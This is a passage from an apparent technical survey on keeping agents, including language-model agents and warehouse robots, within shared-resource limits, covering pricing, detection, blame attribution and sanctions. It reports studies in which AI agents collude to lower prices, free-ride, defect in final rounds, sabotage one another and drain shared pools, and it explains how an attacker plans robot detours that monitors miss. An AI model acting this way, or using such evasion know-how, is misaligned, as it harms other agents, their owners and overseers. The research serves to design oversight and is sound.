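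Suppose agents A and B share 10 units. The first unit is worth 11 to A and 7 to B, and each further unit is worth 1 less to the agent that gets it. At a price of 4, A wants eight units and B wants four, which is two too many. At a price of 5, A wants seven and B wants three, which adds up to 10. If A took one more unit, B would lose a unit worth 5, so the price equals the external cost. If A took two more, B would lose units worth 11 in total and A would pay only 10. That charge would still deter A, because the two units are worth only 7 to it.

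Finding the right price by trial and error is slow if each trial means simulating hundreds of thousands of agents. Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2026), in *Ready from Day 1*, trained models at Amazon to replace those simulations. Their agents are ordering policies, one for each product, and together they must keep deliveries within the warehouses' capacity to receive goods. One model forecasts how much capacity the agents will use at given prices, so a planner can use it to search for prices that keep deliveries within the limit. Another takes a capacity target and produces the prices directly. Both receive a summary of the current mix of products, since price affects orders for some products much more than for others.

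| How the coordinator sets prices | Average excess over capacity | Weeks more than 10% over |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, using the product mix | 1.6% | 5.5% |
| Directly, using only overall totals | 2.0% | 7.5% |
| By search, using the product mix | 4.2% | 11.0% |
| By search, forecasting each product separately | 8.6% | 22.0% |

When the product mix changed sharply, models that took it into account had 16–19% lower forecast errors and 20–51% fewer capacity violations than models that didn't. A sample of about 20,000 products was enough to set prices for 500,000. These control results come from simulation. Wang and colleagues compared only the forecasts with real records. The average forecast error was 11.1% when capacity was restricted and 15.2% when it was not.

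These agents cannot defect, because the charge is a penalty in each agent's objective and their policies respond to it as designed. Even so, the best method exceeded capacity by more than 10% in about one week in 18. A system that cannot tolerate such overloads needs an enforced limit as well as a charge.

### Whether language-model agents respond to prices

A charge can deter an agent only if the agent takes it into account, and most language models consider price when choosing what to buy. *PriceBench* (2026) tested models as booking agents, and 21 became less likely to choose an option as its price rose. Two small models, Gemma3 1B and Phi-2, showed no useful response. For about half of the 21, a fixed discount had the same effect at $100 as at $800. The others responded to the percentage change, so a fixed charge would deter them less when the price was already high.

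A model can stop responding to charges when it is busy with other work. In *AllocBench*, Wang and Xu (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a stream of 60 items of eight types. Haiku could pay a one-time charge to collect the current item and all later items of that type, up to a limit of one, three or five types. Each collected item earned a point. In a version with coloured balls, Haiku paid 14–35% of the time when it first saw a type if the charge was 0, but only 1–6% of the time if the charge was 24 points. When it also had to write code for each type it bought, it paid at 85–100% of first sightings whatever the charge.

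At a charge of 24, almost no purchase was worthwhile, but Haiku used all five of its purchases in the coding version and finished 68.5 points down. In the coloured-balls version, it became more cautious but still overspent badly, finishing 61.8 points down.

The test of changing charges covers only one model. Wang and Xu suggest having one agent decide whether to buy and another write the code, though they haven't tested this. A designer could treat overruns similarly, making the agent stop and compare the charge with its gain before the system grants more time.

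Agents may also fail to bid honestly even when honesty is best for them. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), the winning bid matched the bidder's true value in one of 30 runs with Llama 3.1 8B and in all 30 with Llama 4 Scout, under the same rules. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) examines models' written plans for auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. Only 2.7% of the plans from its main group of models explained why honest bidding is safe, compared with 45% of those from frontier models. More capable models may therefore need less help to bid honestly. All 60 Llama runs still had efficient outcomes, so small bidding errors need not harm the group.

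*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) makes the more fundamental objection that VCG assumes each agent has one true valuation, but a language model's preferences can change with its prompt. When they do, lying is better than honesty for some prompts. Owners can avoid much of this problem by setting the cost of waiting themselves, for example from the penalty in a delivery contract, and having ordinary software report it. The mechanism then requires only that the owner's preferences be stable.

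Agents can also push a price down together. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had Gemini agents bid for shares of a resource. Each agent paid its bid and received a share in proportion to it. If the whole resource is worth 2 to each of two agents, both bid 0.5 in equilibrium. When told in the prompt that they could all bid less, keep the same shares and save money, the agents cut their bids. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half, but the price of the whole resource falls from 1 to 0.2, and that price no longer reflects how scarce the resource is.

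The prompt practically instructed the agents to do this, and agents instructed to maximise only the current round's payoff went to the equilibrium instead. Hiding individual bids is a doubtful remedy, because agents that saw only the total behaved erratically. A price the coordinator posts is harder to manipulate, since agents can lower it only by using less.

### Who pays, and what they can afford

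In the model Friedrich and colleagues use, each agent represents its operator, who benefits from the route and pays for it. But if a company pays a language-model agent's bills and the agent's instructions mention only finishing the task, a charge gives the agent no reason to change its plan. The same is true if someone tops up the agent's credits whenever they run out.

Defenders of charges can answer that the owner still gets the bill and can change the agent's instructions, restrict it or replace it. This is slower, since an owner who reads the bill at the end of the month can't prevent today's overrun. An owner can get a faster response by giving the agent a fixed budget and telling it what unspent credits are worth. But Wang and Xu cite earlier findings that even frontier models overestimate their remaining budget, so the agent would also need software to track its spending.

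Some harms are larger than anything the agent that caused them could pay. In the renewable pool, the deviator's entire planned harvest for the year, 120 units, would cover little more than a third of the 338 units that the other agents lost. An agent that can lose at most *w* will deviate whenever it gains more than *w* by doing so, however much it harms others.

Friedrich and colleagues prove that an agent in their mechanisms never pays more than its route is worth to it. Their proof doesn't extend to charges for overruns, which can grow for as long as the agent overruns. The usual solution is to make the agent's owner liable or take a deposit in advance, and to enforce a limit at the point where the deposit runs out. In the three-agent queue, a deposit of 12 covers three extra turns at 4 each, so the machine should end A's session after the third extra turn.

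### Prices that change too slowly

The right price can change faster than a coordinator updates it. If the load on the same server rose from 4 to 8 before the coordinator updated the price, the old price would cover only a thirtieth of the harm from one extra request per second.

*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) recommends dynamic pricing for shared AI servers, but experience with road tolls suggests that this is difficult. According to *Simple vs. Optimal Congestion Pricing* (2026), most toll systems use much simpler and often fixed charges, because tolls that respond to traffic on each stretch of road are often impractical. Software can change prices more easily, and the blockchain Ethereum does so after every block, or batch of transactions. As *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for the Ethereum Blockchain* (2020) explains, the base fee rises after a block larger than the target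 size and falls after a smaller one, by at most 12.5% each time.

At that rate, the fee takes six full blocks in a row to double and twenty to rise tenfold, so a short burst can end before the fee catches up. *Understand Waiting Time in Transaction Fee Mechanism* (2023) proposes changing the fee more often, in larger steps, or ahead of surges that operators can foresee. Larger steps carry a risk, though, as *Dynamical Analysis of the EIP-1559 Ethereum Fee Market* (2021) finds that step size helps determine whether the fee settles down or fluctuates chaotically.

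Ethereum uses a hard limit as well as the fee to handle bursts. The original proposal capped block size at twice the target, whatever users were willing to pay. Over longer periods, the fee appears to work well. *Transaction Fees on a Honeymoon* (2021) found that average block size was only slightly above the target during a period of steady demand soon after the fee system's launch. A server shared by agents could also combine a limit with a price, using token buckets to stop a burst within seconds and a price to influence how much the agents use over the following minutes or hours.

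## Detecting a deviation and identifying who made it

A designer can't charge an agent for an overrun without knowing that it happened and which agent caused it. The designer has to measure resource use directly, because an agent's report of its own use may be mistaken or dishonest.

### What a total leaves out

If ten agents each have a quota of 10 units a day and their total one day is 105, at least one agent exceeded its quota, but the total doesn't show which. One agent may have taken 15 units while the others took 10, or five may have taken 11 each while the rest took 10. A total can also hide a deviation. If one agent takes 15 units on a day when another needs only 5, and the rest take 10 each, the total is exactly 100.

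Economists call this problem moral hazard in teams. Border's *Moral hazard in teams* explains that if nobody can tell who shirked, everyone's pay has to fall. Suppose one of ten agents deviates and costs the others 5. To make each agent face that cost, the designer would have to charge all ten 5, a total of 50. Holmstrom's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) concludes that someone outside the group has to run such a scheme, because its payments don't balance. Marx and Squintani add that joint penalties may be illegal or against company policy. They study an employer who can't observe effort but can assign workers to monitor one another.

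Suppose robot A is due at a doorway in turn 3 and robot B in turn 5, but the designer finds them stuck there together. Either A was late or B came early, and their positions alone don't show which. Bar-Zev, Stern and Kalech (2014), in *Diagnosing Faults in a Temporal Multi-Agent Resource Allocation*, simulated schedules in which each agent had a 20% chance of being faulty and agents that collided stayed stuck. Given the schedule and the final positions, their program listed every minimal set of faulty agents that could explain those positions. With 15 agents it found 66 such sets on average, and with 40 agents it found 21,535.

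### Meters, signatures and timestamps

Metering each agent separately removes most of this doubt. The resource records which agent made each request, how much it took, and when it started and stopped. In the quota example, the designer can then compare each of the ten agents' usage with the quota of 10. Each agent needs its own credentials, because ten agents that share one access key look like a single agent in the log.

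If agents sign their requests cryptographically, an owner can't later deny that a request came from its agent's key. *PeerReview* (2007) describes a system that keeps a tamper-evident record of what every machine does and compares it with what a reference program would have done. The system requires correct machines to behave deterministically, and an honest machine has to check each of the others periodically. A language model may respond differently to the same input, so replaying its decisions would prove little. The designer can still replay the ordinary software that counts the model's requests and releases its locks.

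Timestamps help to separate the agent that caused a delay from the agents it held up. Natan, Stern and Kalech (2023), in *Blame Attribution for Multi-Agent Path Finding Execution Failures*, compare each robot's position with its plan at every step and sort the differences into three kinds:

- In a **conflict event**, another robot occupies the place the robot was due to enter, or has only just left it.
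- In an **expected event**, the robot is off schedule because of something earlier, but is now moving as planned.
- A **fault event** is any other departure from the plan.

When a robot stops in a doorway for thirty seconds, the stop is a fault event. The robot waiting behind it has a conflict event, followed by expected events, even though both robots are now thirty seconds late.

Natan and colleagues then divide the blame among the fault events using Shapley values. With 13 fault events, the exact calculation took 36 seconds on average and their approximation took 1.62 seconds. They measure harm by the delay of the robot that is furthest behind at the end, which may be the deviator itself. To measure the cost to others, a designer would instead use the total delay to the other robots.

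### When one agent acts on another's instructions

A meter identifies the agent that made a request, but another agent may have told it to make that request. For example, if a planning agent tells a worker to run 500 searches on a quota of 100, and a checking agent that should have stopped the worker lets it continue, the meter identifies only the worker.

Researchers have proposed rules for attributing failures in systems of language-model agents, and these rules lead to different answers. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) looks for the earliest decisive error, which may come well before the failure is visible. In this example, that error is the planner's instruction. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) attributes the failure to the checker if the checker was explicitly responsible for catching the mistake. The instructions in *VerifyMAS*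 (2026) exclude an agent that merely followed a faulty agent's orders, so the worker is responsible only if its own action also contributed. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a single failed run can support several plausible attributions.

These methods rely on records of what the agents did, which are hard to read when they are long. According to *CoLFA* (2026), methods that read the whole record once take little compute but are not very accurate on long, cluttered records, while methods that check suspicious steps one by one take more compute for relatively little extra accuracy. For resource use, it seems better to establish responsibility in advance. Each request can include the name of the agent that ordered it, and the designer can decide whose quota it counts against.

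Blame, like external cost, depends on the baseline against which an agent's behavior is compared. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) defines an agent's marginal inefficiency as the amount the group would gain if that agent alone switched to the best possible behavior. In the ten-player game where the plan lets everyone take 2 units, a player who takes 10 has a marginal inefficiency of 20, but each player who keeps to the plan has one of 4. Because this measure also blames players who keep to the plan, the plan is again the fairer baseline for judging a deviator.

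### Robots that observe one another

*HOLA Robots* (Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues, 2023) describes how to use warehouse robots' own sensors to catch a robot that an attacker has taken over. A central planner gives each robot a route and marks some places as forbidden, perhaps because a person is working there. The attacker wants to send the robot into a forbidden place while the robot reports that it is on its route.

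If the robot blocks a doorway, the next robot can't enter and reports the problem. But a detour through an empty aisle blocks nobody. Wardega and colleagues therefore have every robot report which other robots it sees, and where. The planner knows the routes, so it can calculate what each robot should report. It detects a deviation when, for any robot *i* at any time *t*,

report received from *i* at *t* ≠ report expected from *i* at *t*

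This happens if a robot can't make its move, doesn't see a robot it should have seen, or sees one it shouldn't have.

An attacker who knew every route could still plan a detour that avoided all the other robots. To prevent this, the planner announces only a limited number of steps at a time. An announcement is safe if every forbidden detour a robot could make would be exposed by at least one possible continuation of the plan. Safe announcements therefore deter any attacker who acts only when certain of escaping detection.

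The planner starts with routes from a standard path planner and checks a proposed announcement as follows:

1. It treats one robot as the suspect and moves all the robots along their announced steps.
2. After the announced steps run out, it tracks every place each robot could have reached.
3. It stops at the first moment when another robot might see the suspect.
4. It searches for a detour that takes the suspect through a forbidden place and back in time for that sighting, without passing anywhere another robot might see it.
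5. If it finds one, it shortens the announcement and tries again. Otherwise it moves on to the next suspect.

The check never approves an unsafe announcement, though it can reject a safe one. When the planner announced one step at a time, about 98% of test scenarios passed, so even the shortest announcement had no guarantee in the other 2%. The guarantee also assumes that compromised robots can't coordinate with one another.

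Wardega and colleagues tested the system on 100 random grids with 10 to 100 robots, each of which could see only the squares next to it. They also simulated a bolder attacker that acts even when it might be detected.

| Steps announced | Detours missed without sightings | Detours missed with sightings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 16% |
| More than 25 | up to about 94% | up to about 64% |

Sightings and short announcements work far better together than alone. With 100 robots and the longest announcements that passed the check, the planner missed 22% of the bold attacker's detours. Crowding helped because robots saw one another more often. A deviation in a dense setting is therefore harder to hide, although it affects more agents. The bold attacker succeeded less than 10% of the time when the longest gap between sightings was under 15 steps, and about 70% of the time when it was 40.

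The method doesn't lengthen any route, because the planner leaves the original routes unchanged. It does take computing time, which Wardega and colleagues measured at an average of 48 seconds for 10 robots and about two minutes for 100, and never more than six minutes. They say that announcing one step at a time would slow the robots' work, but they don't report by how much.

Relying on chance sightings leaves gaps, so a designer may prefer to build the sightings into the routes. Yang and Tron (2024), in *Enhancing Security in Multi-Robot Systems*, choose routes on which any robot that enters a forbidden area will miss its next scheduled sighting. A robot with top speed *v* that others see at point *p* and then, *t* steps later, at point *q* can have visited a point *x* in between only if

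distance(*p*, *x*) + distance(*x*, *q*) ≤ *v* · *t*

The points a robot could have visited between two sightings form an ellipse. For example, if the sightings are 3 metres and 10 steps apart and the robot can move half a metre per step, it can travel 5 metres and stray at most 2 metres from the straight line between the sightings. If the sightings are only 6 steps apart, it has no time to stray.

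Building sightings into the plan reduced its quality. In Yang and Tron's test, three robots mapped a room 10 metres square. A secure plan was possible only after the researchers added a fixed checkpoint, such as a security camera, and it still left one corner of the room unexplored. Keeping the robots' original routes required three more robots to provide the sightings.

Even when robots report which others they see, it may be unclear which robot deviated. If robot A reports that it didn't see robot B, then B may have been absent, or A may have been in the wrong place or lying. *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (2023) addresses this by having robots pass signed accusations to one another. It assumes that honest robots accuse only dishonest ones, so every accusation involves at least one dishonest robot. Each robot builds its blocklist from the largest set of accusations it can find in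 which no robot appears twice. That set can't contain more honest robots than dishonest ones, which limits how many honest robots a liar can implicate.

### Detection within *k* steps

Tennenholtz (1997), in *On Stable Multi-Agent Behavior in Face of Uncertainty*, makes the speed of detection a requirement of the plan. He considers two agents that can each observe only their own state, which may include their immediate surroundings. A joint plan is *k*-stable if it reaches the goal and, whenever one agent deviates at time *m*, the other detects it by time *m* + *k* + 1, while carrying out its next *k* actions.

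Suppose the plan has two robots meet every four turns. If a robot that leaves its route can't get back in time for the next meeting, the other robot will notice the detour by then. But if a shortcut lets one robot skip a task and still arrive on time, the plan may not be *k*-stable for any *k*.

To find a *k*-stable plan, Tennenholtz's algorithm examines every sequence of *k* + 1 joint actions from every state. It keeps a sequence if the other agent would detect any deviation from the first action during the remaining *k* joint actions. It then works backwards from the goal, linking sequences that overlap, until it reaches the starting state or runs out of sequences. The work grows polynomially with the number of states for a fixed *k*, but quickly with *k*. Two robots that can each wait or move in four directions have 25 joint actions, so for *k* = 3 the algorithm examines up to 390,625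 sequences from each state.

Tennenholtz also considers plans with no deadline for detection, where an agent has to notice only deviations that prevent the goal. Finding such a plan is NP-complete, although checking a proposed plan is fast.

### False alarms and late alarms

Agents follow the plan in most runs, so even a fairly accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose an agent deviates in 10 of a system's 1,000 daily runs, and the detector catches 90% of deviations and wrongly flags 2% of the other runs. It would flag about 29 runs a day, and about 20 of those would be false alarms.

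| | Runs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deviates | 10 | 9 |
| All agents follow the plan | 990 | about 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | about 29 |

With ten deviations a day, about 31% of the detector's alarms are correct. If an agent deviated in one run a day, about 4% would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct with ten deviations a day, the detector would have to flag no more than about 0.9% of honest runs.

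A second check on the flagged runs can help a lot. If it has the same error rates as the first detector and its mistakes are unrelated, about 8 real deviations and 0.4 false alarms remain. In practice the mistakes will often be related, since a slow network could make an honest agent appear to overrun on both checks. Reading the meter's log is likely to be a better second check than running a similar detector.

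Waiting longer before raising an alarm also reduces false alarms, but a real deviation then does more harm. If the harm is steady,

cost of late detection = harm per step × steps until detection

Suppose a detector eventually catches all ten deviations, and each deviation takes 20 agent-minutes per step from the other agents. Stopping an honest run wastes 30 agent-minutes, and each extra step the detector waits divides the false-alarm rate by five.

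| Steps before the alarm | Honest runs flagged | Cost of false alarms | Cost of late detection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2,970 | 200 | 3,170 |
| 2 | 2% | 594 | 400 | 994 |
| 3 | 0.4% | 119 | 600 | 719 |
| 4 | 0.08% | 24 | 800 | 824 |

Waiting three steps is best here. If each deviation caused a loss of 100 agent-minutes per step instead of 20, the designer should wait only two. In a renewable pool, the harm varies over time. In the earlier example, the other four agents lost nothing for three months and then the pool collapsed, so a detector that waited for their complaints would have been too late. A meter would have shown the deviator's extra 5 units in the first month.

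### Telling a fault from a choice

None of these methods shows why an agent deviated. Rerunning the system with a different payoff gives the best evidence, but a designer can also look for a pattern in the logs.

Suppose a robot earns credit for scanning shelf labels. It stops 40 times in 1,000 crossings of doorways with a label, and 4 times in 1,000 crossings of doorways without one. A bad wheel would probably jam about equally often at both, so the difference suggests that the robot is choosing to stop. It doesn't prove this, since the labels might be confusing the robot's sensors. Tennenholtz considers crash failures, in which an agent permanently stops working. An agent that keeps doing useful work during an overrun hasn't crashed in this sense, though a defector could pretend to have crashed.

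Whether an agent deviates through a fault or by choice, enforced limits and charges work the same way, and the other robots need new routes. The cause matters when the designer decides whether to repair the agent or penalise it. Tennenholtz notes that detection can deter agents that want to avoid punishment, but it doesn't correct the mistakes of agents that are trying to comply. Elimelech, Stern and colleagues, in *Diagnosing resource usage failures in multi-agent systems*, give repair and accountability, including legal accountability, as reasons to identify the faulty vehicle after an accident.

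## Penalising or excluding an agent that deviates

To deter a defector, a penalty has to outweigh its private gain even though the system will miss some deviations. Write *g* for the private gain, *p* for the chance that the system detects the deviation, and *F* for the penalty. If the agent keeps its gain even when the system catches it, deviating doesn't pay as long as

*p* × *F* ≥ *g*

If an agent gains 20 by deviating and has a 25% chance of being caught, the penalty must be at least 80 to offset the gain on average. *Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn* (2026) gives a simpler condition, that the penalty must exceed the gain, but this is enough only if the system catches every deviation. A penalty of 21 would meet that condition here, but the agent would pay only 5.25 on average and keep a net gain of 14.75.

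Honest agents also lose from penalties when the detector makes mistakes. If it wrongly flags an honest agent in 2% of periods, and the penalty is 80, that agent loses an average of 1.6 per period. False alarms also weaken the deterrent, because complying doesn't remove all risk of a fine. Deviating raises that risk from 2% to 25%, so the penalty needed to offset a gain of 20 is 20/0.23, or about 87. Doubling the detection rate would roughly halve both the penalty and the honest agent's loss.

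A designer who doesn't know the agent's private gain can instead set the fine at the external cost divided by the detection rate. If an overrun costs the other agents 4 and the system detects a quarter of overruns, a fine of 16 makes the agent pay an average of 4 per overrun, the same as a charge of 4 on every overrun.

An agent with only 50 to lose and a 25% chance of being fined will still risk a fine of 80 for a gain of 20, because its expected loss is 12.5. The designer can threaten to deny such an agent future access.

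### The value of future cooperation

Suppose two agents share a resource over many rounds, and each earns 10 per round while both keep to the plan. If one defects, it earns 15 in that round, but the other then stops cooperating and both earn 5 in every later round. Let δ be the weight an agent gives to the next round relative to the current one. This weight depends on the agent's patience and on the chance that there will be a next round.

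payoff from cooperating = 10/(1 − δ)

payoff from defecting = 15 + 5δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good if

δ ≥ (temptation − cooperation)/(temptation − punishment) = (15 − 10)/(15 − 5) = 0.5

If the defector lost all access and earned 0 instead of 5, the threshold would fall to 0.33.

The threat of punishment disappears in the last round if agents know it is the last. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) quotes an agent running on a Qwen model that kept all its tokens in the tenth and last round because no punishment could follow, and describes this as a common pattern. But Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found no such defection in Qwen 2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters. These models cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, but did not respond to how close a fixed end was. Whichever way agents behave,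 a designer can keep the threat in place by holding a deposit until after the last round.

### Agents that can be copied, renamed or reset

The threshold of 0.5 assumes that the other agent can recognise the defector next time. Suppose a defector escapes punishment with probability *q* by returning under a new name. With the same payoffs, the condition becomes

δ ≥ 1/(2 − *q*)

An even chance of escape raises the threshold to 0.67. If escape is certain, no weight below 1 is enough.

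Exclusion is a weaker penalty when an owner runs several copies of an agent. An owner with ten copies loses only a tenth of their capacity when the system excludes one. An agent that restarts without its memory can't learn from an earlier penalty, and one that shuts down after its current task has no future access to lose.

*Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, uses sanctions to deter agents that keep a memory and operators who pay attention. For agents without memory or with unresponsive operators, it uses sanctions to contain the harm, for example by limiting how fast an agent can act. It also lets agents and operators look up an agent's current sanctions. Penalties, like quotas, should attach to a verified owner where possible, since the owner remains after an agent changes its name or loses its memory.

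### Graduated sanctions

Ostrom's principles for managing commons call for graduated sanctions, which start small and become more severe if violations continue. *Deliberative Curation* turns this into a sequence of warnings, rate limits, suspended privileges and finally a ban. Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, propose a similar sequence of warning, fine and suspension, with ways for an agent to regain its standing. They argue that a system with only two states, active and suspended, has to treat a minor violation like a blatant one.

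Graduated sanctions also protect honest agents from detection errors. Suppose the detector flags an honest agent in 2% of periods and a persistent deviator in 25%, and each period's result is independent of the others.

| Rule over ten periods | Chance of suspending an honest agent | Chance of suspending a persistent deviator |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend at the first alarm | 18% | 94% |
| Suspend at the third alarm | 0.09% | 47% |

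Suspending an agent only at the third alarm almost eliminates wrongful suspensions, but more than half of deviators are still active after ten periods. The responses to earlier alarms therefore have to limit the harm as well as give a warning.

A slow response is especially risky in a renewable pool. In the earlier example, one of five agents takes 15 units a month instead of 10. If the designer warns the deviator after the first month and excludes it after the second, the stock is already down to 70, and the other four agents, still taking 10 each, empty the pool in the fifth month. If the designer instead suspends the deviator for the second month alone, the stock returns to 100. The deviator gains 5 units and then loses 10, and the other agents lose nothing.

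### Monitoring authorities with quotas

*Courtesy as a Means to Coordinate* (Danassis and Faltings, 2019) uses quotas and punishments to support a convention that agents could otherwise exploit. If 16 wireless devices share four channels, each device can transmit once in a cycle of four time slots. A successful transmission earns 1, but devices that choose the same channel in the same slot collide and lose 1 each. After a collision, a courteous device gives up its claim to that channel in that slot with a fixed probability. A device with no channel in a slot watches a random channel and, if it is free, claims it for that slot in later cycles.

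A device that never gives way can drive the others off a channel. Danassis and Faltings therefore add monitoring authorities, such as the network's access points, which log successful transmissions and allow each device one per cycle. The authorities don't need to know the devices' plans or preferences. The system can punish a violation individually, by no longer relaying the offender's data, or collectively, by denying access to everyone. If one of 16 devices broke the rule and all 16 were shut out for a cycle, the 15 that complied would lose up to 15 transmissions in total.

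With these quotas, courtesy is close to the best strategy if devices give enough weight to the future. Danassis and Faltings prove a lower bound on a courteous device's payoff as a share of the best it could get. If the devices take an average of 100 slots to settle into a pattern, a device with a discount factor δ of 0.9999 per slot gets at least 95% of the best payoff. With a δ of 0.99, the value in their simulations, the bound would guarantee nothing. The simulated devices settled quickly and shared the channels equally, but the software prevented any device from transmitting twice in the same cycle. Danassis and Faltings therefore tested an enforced quota and assumed that a punishment would work as well.

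### When agents write their own penalties

Language-model agents can also write the rules and decide when to exclude one another. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested this in GovSim-SelfGovern, a version of GovSim where five agents fish a shared lake for up to twelve rounds. Each agent needs seven fish per round and drops out if its catch and savings fall short. The agents can propose laws as short Python programs. Software tests each law and shows its immediate effects before the agents decide by majority vote. Laws can cap catches, set penalties, move resources between agents, or exile an agent. By default, the system takes back everything caught above a cap, and no law can increase that penalty.

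Rehm ran eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba's Qwen family and Mistral, each five times per condition. When the lake could support everyone, writing laws raised the share of runs that lasted all twelve rounds without starvation from 52.5% to 75%, but this gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When fish were just sufficient, the share was 5% with or without laws. When there were too few fish for five agents, it was 2.5% with laws and 0% without.

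The agents often proposed exile but rarely voted for it.

| Type of law | Share of 2,171 proposals | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch cap | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare transfer | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Exile, with the preview naming who would go | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Exile, with the preview naming nobody | 4.5% | 7.1% |

To find out why previews mattered, Rehm had the models vote on versions of one law from an earlier run. They approved it on 8.3% of ballots when it would exile a named agent at once, and on 54.7% when it would do so only if the stock fell further. Most voters understood the delayed version, since two-thirds mentioned the removal in their reasons. In a follow-up test, delay mattered more than anonymity. Approval was 15% for immediate exile without a name and 9.3% with one, compared with 55% and 33% for delayed exile.

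Scarcity and wording also changed the votes. In a separate set of 5,760 ballots, agents accepted their own exile 4% of the time when fish were plentiful and 34% when there were too few. Under the same shortage, a note about duty to the community raised acceptance to 91%, and a note about self-interest cut it to 2.5%. The duty note also praised exile and promised a reward for sacrifice, so Rehm treats its effect as an upper limit.

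These votes are weak evidence about punishment, because most exile laws were attempts to match the group's size to the food supply. The law in the preview test would have removed the agent that caught the fewest fish, five when the others had caught seven. Money in reserve often made exile unnecessary. With 100 units in a shared treasury, the share of runs that survived the worst shortage without starvation rose to 27.5%, and ten of those eleven runs kept all five agents.

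The results suggest settling the rules for exclusion before a case arises. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own exile laws 85% of the time when the preview named another agent, but only 3% of the time when it named Qwen. Leaving each case to a vote would also let the agents facing exile vote on it.

### An agent that nobody can punish

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, one agent has more power than the other three, who can't punish it or talk to one another. The four agents draw on a pool of $120, and whatever they leave doubles, up to $120. In the first version, the powerful agent is a boss who chooses after seeing what the others took, but no agent can take more than $30 per round. In the second, it is a king who also chooses last but can take everything that remains. In the third, the king can lie about the size of the pool.

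The study ran eleven models five times in each version. Compared with a group of equals, the share of runs in which the pool lasted twelve rounds fell by 34.5% with a boss, 72.7% with a king, and 87.3% with a king who could lie. The cap made a large difference for some models. With GPT-5, the pool lasted in all five runs with a boss and none with a king.

The kings had good reason to hold back even without a penalty. Each agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves. If the three weaker agents each take $15 from a full pool, $75 remains. A king earns 20 points by taking $15, and the pool refills. Taking all $75 earns the king 25 points, but the others lose 45 points in total and the pool is gone. The threshold under the repeated-game condition is (25 − 20)/(25 − 0), or 0.2, so even a fairly impatient king should wait until the last round to take everything.

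In the runs that survived with GPT-4o and o3, the kings took little at first and a large share at the end. With GPT-4o-mini, the king took 96% of the remainder on average and the pool lasted one round. Yet all six models given a separate reasoning test correctly answered at least 92% of questions about whether taking everything at once or harvesting sustainably would yield more. A penalty also relies on the agent acting on a later loss, so it may fail with the same models, while an enforced cap doesn't rely on this.

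### Retaliation and harm to bystanders

Punishment can start a cycle of retaliation that harms both sides and anyone who depends on them. Suppose two agents earn 10 each per round when both cooperate. If only one defects, it earns 15 and the other earns 0. Each agent copies the other's last move. If one mistakes the other's cooperation for defection, it defects in return, and they then take turns defecting. Each now averages 7.5 per round instead of 10. If each agent makes this mistake in 2% of rounds, a cycle will start after about 25 rounds on average.

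Anthropic's agents sabotaged one another after they mistook conflicting work for deliberate obstruction. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* quotes a Mixtral agent that decided not to punish anyone because punishment might start a cycle of retaliation, but everyone had contributed in that round. In a test by Yao and colleagues, an agent retaliated when its opponent broke a pattern of cooperation but cooperated again once the opponent backed down. The experimenters controlled the opponent's moves, so the test couldn't show whether two agents free to respond would have stopped retaliating.

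Agents that have to punish one another may also leave the punishing to others. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), each unit of punishment costs the punisher one token, so an agent does better if another agent pays to enforce the rules. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) reports that contribution rates in that study were 69–94% for traditional language models but only 27–63% for reasoning models, which explicitly reasoned their way towards free-riding. By contrast, *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* cites experiments on people in which punishment by peers sustained cooperation and participants chose to join groups that used sanctions.

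Defenders of punishment can reply that a central authority should apply it, in graduated steps and with a right of appeal. The injured agents then don't need to retaliate, and a single mistake has limited consequences. Agents also seem to prefer central penalties. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed rules for their group in 30 runs and never proposed that one agent pay to punish another. They proposed only penalties that the system or an overseer would apply.

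Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in a companion paper also called *Institutional AI*, tested central penalties on pairs of language-model agents that ran competing firms. The firms could raise profits at their customers' expense by dividing the market between them. Software monitored public market results and applied escalating penalties from a published list, which also set out how a firm could regain its standing. Severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%, with 90 runs in each condition. A ban in the prompt brought no reliable improvement.

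This is good evidence that enforced penalties can work where instructions fail. It doesn't show that central penalties cause less retaliation than peer punishment, because the experiment had no condition where the firms punished each other. The experiment also tested together monitoring, graduated penalties and ways for penalised firms to be reinstated, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

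The evidence for appeals is weaker. Voters read in one of Rehm's notes that exile required a documented violation, public evidence and an earlier warning. The proposed exile of another agent met none of these conditions and should have failed every time, but approval fell only from 50% to 22.5%. A designer would therefore do better to have software check such conditions before a penalty takes effect.

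Appeals could also reduce the expected loss that deterrence imposes on honest agents. Suppose a check of the meter's log overturns nine in ten false alarms but also one in five correct ones. The effective detection rate falls from 25% to 20%, so the penalty has to rise from 80 to 100 to meet the simple condition. But the system now penalises an honest agent only 0.2% of the time, and its expected loss falls from 1.6 to 0.2 per period.

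A penalty imposed by a central authority can still harm bystanders. If the authority suspends a delivery robot, the other robots have to take over its deliveries, so a fine is usually better for them if the robot's owner can pay it.

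## Repairing the plan after a deviation

Fining or suspending a late agent doesn't put the others back on schedule. They can carry on as planned, all stop until it is ready, adjust locally around it, or switch to a new plan.

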